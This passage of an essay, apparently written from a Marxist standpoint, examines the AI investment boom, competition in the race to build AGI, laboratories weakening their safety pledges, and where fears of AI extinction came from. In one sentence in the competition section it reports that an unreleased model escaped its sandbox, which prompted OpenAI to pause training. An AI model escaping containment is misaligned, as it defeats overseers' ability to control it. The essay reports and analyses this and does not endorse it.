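Roberts expected OpenAI to burn $17 billion in 2026 and cites projected losses of $85 billion by 2028. But *Awaiting the Crash?* warns that the companies' "commitments" range from binding contracts to little more than suggestions, so the last row may overstate what they will have to pay.

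Revenue has also grown much faster than we would expect if the sceptics were right. Timcke's discussion of fragile business models uses Anthropic's revenue of $5 billion and valuation of about $61 billion, but his own introduction reports that by mid-2026 the company had reached annualised revenue of $47 billion and a valuation of about $965 billion. That more than ninefold growth in revenue is hard to reconcile with his statement that the company may face permanent barriers to profit. The valuation grew even faster, from about 12 times revenue to about 20 times. Investors were paying more for future growth, so speculation on the product had increased along with its success.

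*After AI* quotes a JP Morgan estimate that the industry would need about $650 billion a year in revenue, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on its planned investment. Roberts says the hyperscalers would need an additional $2 trillion to $5 trillion in revenue. The amount needed depends heavily on how long the chips last. If companies invest $5 trillion and spend three-quarters of it on computing equipment, roughly the share that *After AI* reports, a 10% return would be $500 billion a year. Replacing the equipment would cost another $750 billion a year if it lasts five years, or $375 billion if it lasts ten. The total would then be $1.25 trillion or $875 billion a year, before electricity and staff. On these assumptions JP Morgan's figure is too low, although replacement equipment may cost less for the same computing power.

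Lenders carry a growing part of this risk. Meta, for example, is building a $30 billion data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. Bondholders supply most of the money and Meta rents the finished building, so most of the debt stays off Meta's accounts. *After AI* argues that Meta arranged this to protect itself in case superintelligence does not arrive. Such arrangements matter because borrowers who default can bring down their lenders, and then the lenders' lenders, whereas a fall in share prices mainly hurts shareholders. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reported that the building boom had pushed even companies as rich as Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more cash than they take in.

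Share prices began to fall soon afterwards. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*). The index fell again on 4 December, closing at 24,187 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*). By comparison, the S&P 500, a broader index of large companies, lost 49% after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000.

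The falls in share prices fit the idea of fictitious capital, since they happened because investors had become more doubtful about the future. But economists of every school think that share prices depend on expected profits. The distinctive Marxist claim is that a shortage of good investments elsewhere inflated those expectations.

### Why AGI and not something else?

The biggest spenders were among the most profitable companies in the world, which seems to contradict an explanation based on low profits. They better fit a different Marxist theory, set out by the American economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy in *Monopoly Capital* (1966), that giant firms make more profit than they can find places to invest. For years the technology companies spent enormous sums buying back their own shares, as firms with too few places to invest might do. According to *Awaiting the Crash?*, they are now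 stopping those purchases to pay for data centres. The buybacks are good evidence that the companies had surplus capital, but not that their profits were falling.

Surplus capital explains why investors put their money somewhere, but not why they chose AGI. Suppose they think a company has a 5% chance of building a machine that will earn $2 trillion a year, and will otherwise earn nothing. Its expected earnings are $100 billion a year. Investors who demand a 10% return would value the company at $1 trillion. If low returns elsewhere led them to accept 5%, they would value it at $2 trillion. Low returns elsewhere can therefore double the company's price. But if investors thought it had no chance of building the machine, it would be worth nothing to them at any rate of return.

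Something must also have persuaded them that the chance was real. According to Roberts, profitability in the productive sector was falling through the 2010s, and borrowing was very cheap for most of that decade. Surplus capital went into share buybacks, property, ride-hailing companies and cryptocurrency. Investment in AGI came nowhere near its present scale until after ChatGPT appeared. The capital had been available for years, but the technology had changed. Competition also matters, since each company fears what will happen if a rival builds AGI first.

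The promise of AGI seems to have made investors and executives more tolerant of losses. Storm quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "I don't care if we burn $50 billion a year, we're building AGI." An executive selling ordinary office software could hardly say that to shareholders. But Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came from customers who were already using its models and did not need to believe in AGI to find a programming assistant worth the price.

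### The railway comparison

Investors can lose fortunes on a technology that works, and Roberts's *AI and the railway mania* uses Britain in the 1840s as its main example. In 1846, Parliament passed 263 acts for new railway companies, with plans for 9,500 miles of track. The companies never built about a third of the lines, and some of the companies were frauds. Share prices collapsed around 1847. Marx, who called the affair the "railway swindle", noted that investors had apparently expected much more than the average rate of profit when that average was falling. Yet some 6,000 miles of railway survived and contributed to the long boom of the 1850s.

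Something similar happened in the United States, where the bank Jay Cooke & Co. failed in 1873 after financing a railway to the Pacific north-west, and a worldwide depression followed. The country still ended up with a coast-to-coast rail network. Roberts estimates that railway investment peaked at 6% of American GDP, compared with 1.2% for AI data centres in late 2025. By June 2026 he had come to expect AI investment to far exceed railway investment. But the four largest spenders' plans for that year came to less than 2.5% of GDP, although other companies were building too.

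*After AI* doubts that this boom would leave as much behind. Rails and fibre-optic cables stay useful for decades, while AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. If investment stopped suddenly, the supply of computing power could shrink and AI could become scarcer. This is a good objection about chips, but buildings and power connections last much longer, and trained models do not wear out. Anyone with suitable hardware could keep running them, and researchers would still know how to make them. A crash could therefore ruin the companies' shareholders without removing the technology or the dangers that some people see in it.

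A crash could still do severe damage. Roberts cites an estimate by Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would wipe out $20 trillion of American household wealth and another $15 trillion abroad. Such a crash would not show that a falling rate of profit was the cause. Britain's railway crash did follow a fall in profitability, but one can find such a fall before almost any crash by looking back far enough.

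### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Roberts, Timcke and Storm all expect a crash or at least a serious correction, so a crash by itself would not show which of them was right. Customers' behaviour afterwards would be better evidence. If share prices halved while firms went on paying for AI, the boom would resemble the railway boom, in which investors overpriced a sound technology. Storm's view would gain support if customers cancelled their contracts as soon as AI companies charged enough to cover their costs, including new chips.

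If overaccumulation is the main cause of AI investment, investors who abandon AI should soon put comparable sums into another venture that might pay off only in the distant future, because they would still lack good investments in ordinary production. AI spending should also weaken when factories and other ordinary businesses become more profitable, even if the models keep improving. The technology would be the better explanation if spending followed the models' abilities and revenue regardless of profits elsewhere.

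A long upswing would take years to confirm. Profits would have to rise at many companies besides Nvidia and the hyperscalers, and output per hour would have to grow considerably faster than its long-run average. Such an upswing would clearly test Mandel's theory if it happened without a war, a defeat for labour or another outside shock that could plausibly have caused it.

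## Does competition explain the race to build AGI?

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory could align and monitor its models well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". (To align a model is to make it pursue the aims its developers intend.) OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, three days earlier. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes executives who believe they cannot safely slow the race alone. A shortage of profitable investments might explain where these companies get their money, but not why people who think the product is dangerous hurry to build it. Marx argued that owners act against their own wishes because competition leaves them little choice.

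### Extra surplus value

Marx gives an example in *Capital*, using the old British money in which twelve pence made a shilling. Workers in some trade make 12 articles in a twelve-hour day. Each article uses up sixpence of materials and tools, and labour adds another sixpence, so it sells for a shilling. One owner then finds a method that doubles output to 24. A day's labour still adds six shillings of value, but this is now spread over 24 articles, so each contains threepence from labour and sixpence from materials and tools, or ninepence in total. To sell the larger output, the owner cuts the price to tenpence, which is still a penny more than the article's value. Marx calls that penny extra surplus value.

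A day's wages in the example are five shillings. Marx does not work out what happens to the owner's rivals, but his figures are enough to do so:

| Owner | Articles a day | Price | Sales | Materials and tools | Wages | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, old method | 12 | 12d | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| Innovator | 24 | 10d | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| Rival with old method | 12 | 10d | 10s | 6s | 5s | −1s |
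| Everyone, new method | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |
| Last owner with old method | 12 | 9d | 9s | 6s | 5s | −2s |

The innovator's surplus triples to three shillings a day, while a rival who matches the new price with the old method loses one shilling a day. Once every owner has copied the method, the price falls to ninepence and each owner's surplus returns to one shilling a day, although each now spends 17 shillings a day instead of 11. The owners have gained nothing, but any owner who had kept the old method would be losing two shillings a day.

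Marx calls the pressure on owners to adopt cheaper methods of production a "coercive law of competition". An owner who thought a new method dangerous could refuse it, but would lose money and eventually lose customers to a less scrupulous rival. The argument assumes several competing owners, but not that they are greedy. It also does not depend on the labour theory of value, since any economist could make it using costs instead of values.

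Unlike Marx's workshops, AI laboratories compete mainly by making better models, and most have lost money for years. A laboratory that falls behind may therefore lose its investors before its customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Marx's innovator earns extra profit only until rivals catch up, but some people expect the first company with AGI to stay ahead permanently because the system would help build its successors. Anyone who believes that has a reason to race even without an immediate profit.

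### What happened to the laboratories' promises

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The next year, Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders got it to promise an ethics board and a ban on military use. In February 2025, Google dropped its general pledge not to build AI for weapons. In the post announcing the new principles, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

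OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, partly in response to DeepMind. That May, Sam Altman had written to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned against a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it, though OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money, with a cap on investors' returns, and it removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows it to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

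Several former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the plan was to start a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company would attract the best staff and rivals would copy its practices to compete for those staff. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, promised to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic weakened that promise in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense when competitors were pressing ahead.

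In each case managers gave competition as a reason for changing course, but this could also be an excuse. The clause in OpenAI's framework is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because OpenAI stated in advance that it might change its conduct in response to a rival's. Anthropic makes a similar admission in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic says it would expect these numbers to change if the laboratories coordinated.

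Competition still left companies some choice. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. Marx's table is consistent with this, since the innovator could spend two shillings a day on safety and still earn as much as before, while its rivals have nothing to spare. This fits Amodei's remark that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, though he adds that being ahead also speeds up the field.

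The theory explains less about how the race began. OpenAI's founders had no product to defend and could have stayed out. They entered because they thought AGI was possible and did not trust Google with it. Leaving became much harder once they had hired staff and taken investors' money. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not stop the work from moving to another company, and he was back within five days.

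### The race as a game

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a similar problem without drawing on Marx in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

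A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3, with e = 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up can overtake by choosing just under 0.5. Winning that way is worth about 0.5 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it overtakes. If the leader drops to 0.6, the runner-up would have to go below 0.3 to win, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.3. It no longer gains by overtaking. In general, the leader's safety level is

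s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is its lead. In the example, the race produces a 40% chance of disaster, although either team could have avoided the risk if it had been alone.

More teams usually increase the danger because the two most capable are likely to be closer together. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, average safety is therefore a third with two teams and a sixth with five. These numbers depend on an arbitrary scale and do not estimate the risk from real AI. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

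Both theories predict that rivals will cut corners, but for different reasons. In the game, teams cut corners because they care who wins, so the danger disappears if they stop caring. In Marx's account, a firm that falls behind goes bankrupt even if its owner doesn't mind losing to a competitor. The game also ends when one team wins, while Marx's competition starts again with each new production method.

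### Can an agreement work under private ownership?

Game theorists think an agreement can work if it changes the pay-offs. Teams could share the winnings, which would lower e, or submit to inspectors and penalties. If an enforceable law required a safety level of at least 0.9, no team could win by going lower. In the model, none of this requires the teams to stop being private companies.

Many Marxists, including Foster, who calls for revolution, are more pessimistic. On this view, owners whose firms must grow to survive will break an agreement, find a way around it or get the government to weaken it.

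Marx's evidence is less discouraging. In another chapter of *Capital*, he records that 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked in 1863 for a law to limit children's working hours. They deplored the hours but said no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent them. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries the next year, and the firms stayed in private hands. The AI executives who now ask governments to restrain them are in much the same position as these firms.

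Marx credited the Factory Acts to decades of pressure from workers, and he described how mill owners responded to a shorter day by running their machines faster. The acts still protected children, though they did not end competition. A Marxist could fairly reply that Parliament had authority over every pottery in Staffordshire, whereas no government has authority over AI laboratories in both California and China.

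### If AI is a monopoly, who is racing?

Several Marxists describe the technology companies as monopolists or landlords. In the essay that Janata Weekly reprinted, Foster says that four "Great Houses of AI" (Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta) dominate data centres and that Nvidia "monopolizes 80 to 90 percent" of the specialised chips. The French economist Cédric Durand argues in *How Silicon Valley Unleashed Techno-Feudalism* (2024) that such firms profit less from producing things than from controlling data and platforms that others cannot do without. Pasquinelli made a related argument in 2009, that Google collects rent on knowledge that everyone who links web pages helps to produce.

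Rent poses a problem for an explanation based on competition. If AI companies lived on secure rents, they would have no need to rebuild their products every six months. We would expect them to invest cautiously and delay any product that might disturb their income.

Google did roughly that at first. Its researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and it announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021. But it did not offer the public a general chatbot until March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google's search monopoly gave it money and time, which can explain how it could afford to race. Competition better explains why it started when it did, since it hurried only after a release by OpenAI, a much smaller company without such a monopoly.

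Different parts of the industry also have different structures. Nvidia has a near-monopoly in chips, and it sells to most of the competitors, so it profits from the race whoever wins. Three companies dominate cloud computing. Competition is fiercest among the firms that build models. Lenin wrote in 1916 that monopolies exist "above" and "alongside" free competition instead of abolishing it, and this describes the AI industry well. But a Marxist who uses monopoly to explain high profits and competition to explain heavy spending has to say in advance which applies where, because otherwise the theory could accommodate any behaviour.

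A company that built AI without rivals could also have spent longer on safety, as the leader can in the game when Δ is large, but the public would have had to trust it with enormous power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends competition on these grounds, saying that it "helps prevent a concentration of power".

### Rivalry between states

Governments have their own reasons to race. Curi and colleagues quote Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who rejected a slowdown in September 2026 without mentioning profits. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

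The Marxist theory of imperialism connects this rivalry with competition between firms. In Nikolai Bukharin and Lenin's version, developed during the First World War, companies grow so large that they depend on the state to win them markets and raw materials abroad, and commercial competition turns into a struggle between states. Timcke applies similar ideas to AI, noting that powerful states now cite national security to restrict transfers of advanced chips and AI systems. On this account, the US government defends American companies' lead because American power depends on it.

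But states without capitalists have raced too. The Soviet Union had no private arms firms or shareholders when it tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. The Mayak plant, which made plutonium for the bomb, poured radioactive waste into the Techa river from 1949, exposing about 28,000 people who lived downstream. The plant was publicly owned, but the government still neglected safety because it was afraid of falling behind.

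One Marxist reply is that the Soviet Union was only responding to a capitalist threat. This is plausible for the Soviet bomb of 1949, but it does not explain why China continued with its own bomb after the Soviet Union withdrew its help in 1959, or why the two countries' armies fought on their border ten years later. Tony Cliff, a British Trotskyist, argued more boldly that the Soviet state acted as a single capitalist firm, and that military competition with the West forced it to invest in heavy industry just as a market would have done.

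Cliff's theory describes the pressure well, but it applies the word "capital" to anything that competes. City-states and empires had arms races long before wage labour was common. If military rivalry is enough to produce a race, abolishing private ownership in one country or even several would not end it.

The American government started the Manhattan Project and owned the result, whereas private companies started the race for AGI and have paid for most of it. For years governments took much less interest. Competition between firms therefore explains the early stages better than rivalry between states does, while fear of China helps to explain why Washington has been so reluctant to slow the firms down, even though some of their leaders now ask it to.

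### The proposals to slow down

By the autumn of 2026 the companies were openly discussing limits. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had discussed with his staff coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

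At the end of September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, but President Trump described it only as "morally binding". The pottery owners of 1863 doubted that this kind of voluntary agreement between competitors would work.

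OpenAI's proposal of 30 November was more specific. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted all leading laboratories to accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They also said that pausing training in September had come "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without these details, the proposal does not change any company's incentives to compete.

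They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered four days later by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as a limit. It is measured after pre-training, so it leaves out what the model gains from reinforcement learning. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. When Marx's mill owners could no longer lengthen the working day, they made the same kind of adjustment by running the machines faster.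 Limits would therefore have to cover several measures and change as companies found ways around them.

Companies can't enforce a common limit without knowing each other's progress, but publishing the figures carries the risk that Armstrong and colleagues identified. If the talks fail, a laboratory that has learned it is only slightly behind will have more reason to cut corners. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the data "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

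Self-interest could also explain the proposals. Companies that agree to develop more slowly could save money and protect their lead over newcomers, as members of a cartel do. Karpf points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. The laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls that request "a ruse". The companies' motives matter less if outsiders set and enforce the limit. A genuine safety rule would also apply to the leading company, and would not let the companies agree on prices or shut out a newcomer that met the same standard.

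Governments already have some of the necessary power. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the American government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. The government's ability to take a privately owned product off the market counts against any simple theory that the state does whatever its largest companies want.

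China published its own draft export controls on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), they cover 23 technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But export controls restrict who can obtain a technology. Neither these controls nor the American ones on chips stop a country's own laboratories from making their next models as powerful as they can.

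Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported in September that China and the US had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. Telling a rival about an accident is much easier than letting its inspectors into a laboratory. A limit on perplexity would require something like those inspections, since nobody can measure an unreleased model from outside. A treaty might have to begin with chips, which are easier to detect.

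## How do these theories explain the spread of talk about AGI and extinction?

In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI and wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Marxists and other critics on the left explain in several ways why the heads of AI companies talk like this. Their explanations often treat three questions as one: where the ideas about AGI and extinction came from, why they spread, and why firms and governments took them up. An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about the others, since a company can profit from a fear that other people had long before the company existed.

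### AGI as a reason to invest

The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI keeps investors funding AI and excuses the damage AI does in the meantime. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate. He said that people were not set up to cooperate against climate change, and that AI had a better chance of solving it. Unlike promoters of earlier technical fixes, promoters of AGI do not have to show how it would solve the problem.

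The institute compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on AI. Officials hoped for new weapons and feared that Japan would get ahead, but the programme failed even by its own standards.

AI Now adds that warnings of extinction help the industry, because they make AI sound very powerful and give the United States a reason to keep it from China. But a promise and a foreign rival were enough to get the Reagan programme its billion dollars, without any talk of extinction. The argument that the industry gains from promising AGI is therefore stronger than the argument that it gains from warning of extinction.

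### Extinction warnings as a claim to power

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that warnings of catastrophe do more than advertise, because they also let company heads present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians". If AGI is coming anyway and could kill everyone, the public seems to need a responsible company to build it first. That company can then ask for huge investment, light regulation and the right to make the important decisions itself. Its safety researchers give it moral cover, since ordinary rules about working conditions look trivial beside human survival.

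O'Sullivan argues that the failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023 shows how little the talk of saving humanity mattered once it threatened Microsoft's investment. He is right that Microsoft's interests won. But two of the directors who voted to remove Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and takes extinction risks seriously. They were willing to damage the company, which is hard to explain if concern about AI was only a way to raise money for it.

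O'Sullivan's remedies include requiring developers to prove a system is safe before releasing it and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction ask for the same things.

### Workers without wages

A more distinctively Marxist explanation starts from employers' interest in a machine that could do most paid work, whether or not anyone can build it. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, doubt that AI will permanently replace mental labour, but expect it to make that labour much cheaper, which would raise relative surplus value. On their account, the promise of a kindly superintelligence makes the disruption easier to accept, and AGI becomes "a necessary evil" on the way to abundance.

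Portella applies a similar idea to the fear of AI. He thinks stories about rebellious machines express "misplaced class anxiety", in which people who live off others' work fear the workers. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* fits this idea well. Čapek took the word "robot" from the Czech for forced labour, and his robots are factory workers who rise up and kill almost everyone. Portella also cites the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who believed that we fear robots because we can only imagine machines as slaves.

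This may explain why films about killer robots are popular. It fits the past two decades' arguments about extinction less well, because they do not depend on machines resenting humans. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine destroys humanity while making as many paperclips as it can.

### Intelligence as a ranking

Pasquinelli's history of psychometrics suggests another source of talk about AGI. By ranking people on a single scale of "general intelligence", psychologists made it natural to imagine a machine higher up the scale. Some direct evidence for this comes from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a March 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers which claimed that the model GPT-4 showed early signs of AGI. The paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement in which 52 academics defended IQ testing during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence,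 class and race.

The fear does not depend on the IQ scale, however. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He compared the machine with people one activity at a time. Someone who rejects IQ can still ask what would happen if machines became better than people at programming, persuasion and military planning.

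### Science fiction and scripture

The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan noticed that several technology leaders admire the Scottish socialist novelist Iain M. Banks. His Culture novels describe a society without money or compulsory work, run by superintelligent "Minds" for everyone's benefit. Hassabis has called them the best picture of a future after AGI, Amodei discusses one in an essay on the benefits of AI, and Musk named his family's investment office after another of the novels. The Culture also has a secret service, Special Circumstances, that does terrible things for good ends. Boucher and McAvan argue that executives miss the novels' irony and find in them an excuse for harm in the present.

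They caution that fiction does not determine what these men do. The novels can explain some of the executives' vocabulary and perhaps some of their optimism, but they don't explain the fear of extinction well, since most of Banks's Minds are benevolent.

The same article attacks longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now. Bostrom has estimated that a civilisation spread across the stars could contain 10⁵⁸ digital lives. Boucher and McAvan divide the 10 billion people who may be alive at mid-century by that number and get 1/10⁴⁸. They conclude that, on this view, people alive today count for almost nothing and their leaders may sacrifice them.

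Weighing lives in this way could excuse terrible acts, but it is a bad argument for building AGI quickly. Executives who cite the size of the future as a reason to hurry use only the part of the argument that suits them, because the same reasoning favours delay if delay makes extinction even slightly less likely. Suppose that humanity will last a billion years if it survives this century. Delaying AGI by ten years would lose a hundred-millionth of that future. If the delay reduced the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, the gain would be 100,000 times the loss. Bostrom reached the same conclusion in 2003, writing that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

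*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) traces the story of AGI and extinction to religion instead. In Jewish and Christian prophecy, a corrupt world passes through a time of suffering before a saviour brings paradise. In the AI version, the saviour is the researcher who makes superintelligence safe. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. But a danger can fit this pattern and still be real. One of Thelot's own non-religious examples is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment, and asteroids do hit the Earth.

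### A fear older than the industry

| Date | Event | Commercial stake of those speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Alan Turing says in a lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage | Little or none |
| 1965 | Good describes machines that design better machines | Little or none |
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky helps to found the Singularity Institute to speed up AI, then turns to its dangers | Donations |
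| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Book sales and research grants |
| February 2015 | Altman warns of superhuman AI on his blog | Invests in start-ups; co-founds OpenAI ten months later |
| May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign a statement on extinction | Very large for the company heads, small for most academics |
| October 2025 | An open letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence | The heads of the leading laboratories do not sign |
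| November 2026 | OpenAI's leaders propose limits | Very large |

The present boom cannot be the origin of these ideas, because Good wrote about an ultraintelligent machine in 1965, when nobody was selling AGI. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He had worked in British code-breaking and American defence research, which supports O'Sullivan's point that the Cold War influenced this way of thinking.

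Experts were also taking the possibility seriously before there was much money in it. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups of them in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. On average, respondents put the chance that it would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three. Some of the groups were attendees at conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, so they were not typical of the field.

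AI Now has better evidence for its claim that people who feared AGI did as much as anyone to speed up the industry. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly because he had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. In 2015, before he had an AI company to promote, Altman himself called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a warning quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The fear thus helped to create the companies, whereas a theory that explains it as marketing would suggest that the companies came first.

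### Who paid for the warnings?

O'Sullivan argues that these ideas spread because effective altruists gave their proponents money and access to governments. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015. In 2021 the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave the institute a donation worth about $665 million. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, spent roughly $46 million on AI safety in 2023. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board.

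Some of these donors have also invested in the companies. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. People who pay for research on the dangers of AI may therefore also profit from AI.

These grants help to explain how the ideas spread, because without them there would have been fewer institutes, fellowships and government advisers. But the donors mostly made their fortunes elsewhere and paid for work on a danger they already believed in. Their spending was also small next to the industry's. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite a figure of $25.2 billion for investment in generative AI in 2023, about 550 times what Open Philanthropy spent on safety that year. Their simpler explanation for why investment and fear grew together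 is that ChatGPT caused both.

### What researchers think

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco released a one-sentence statement that called for the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but so did hundreds of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks.

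In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the largest survey measuring this fear. It asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, refused to take part because he thought the questions promoted the idea that AI threatens our existence.

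Researchers who worry about extinction might also have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts defends the survey in its *FAQ* by pointing out that 15% of those invited responded. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey at University College London, designed to find out whether "a few powerful voices" in public debate represented the field. Its response rate was 4%. Neither rate is high enough to rule out a biased sample.

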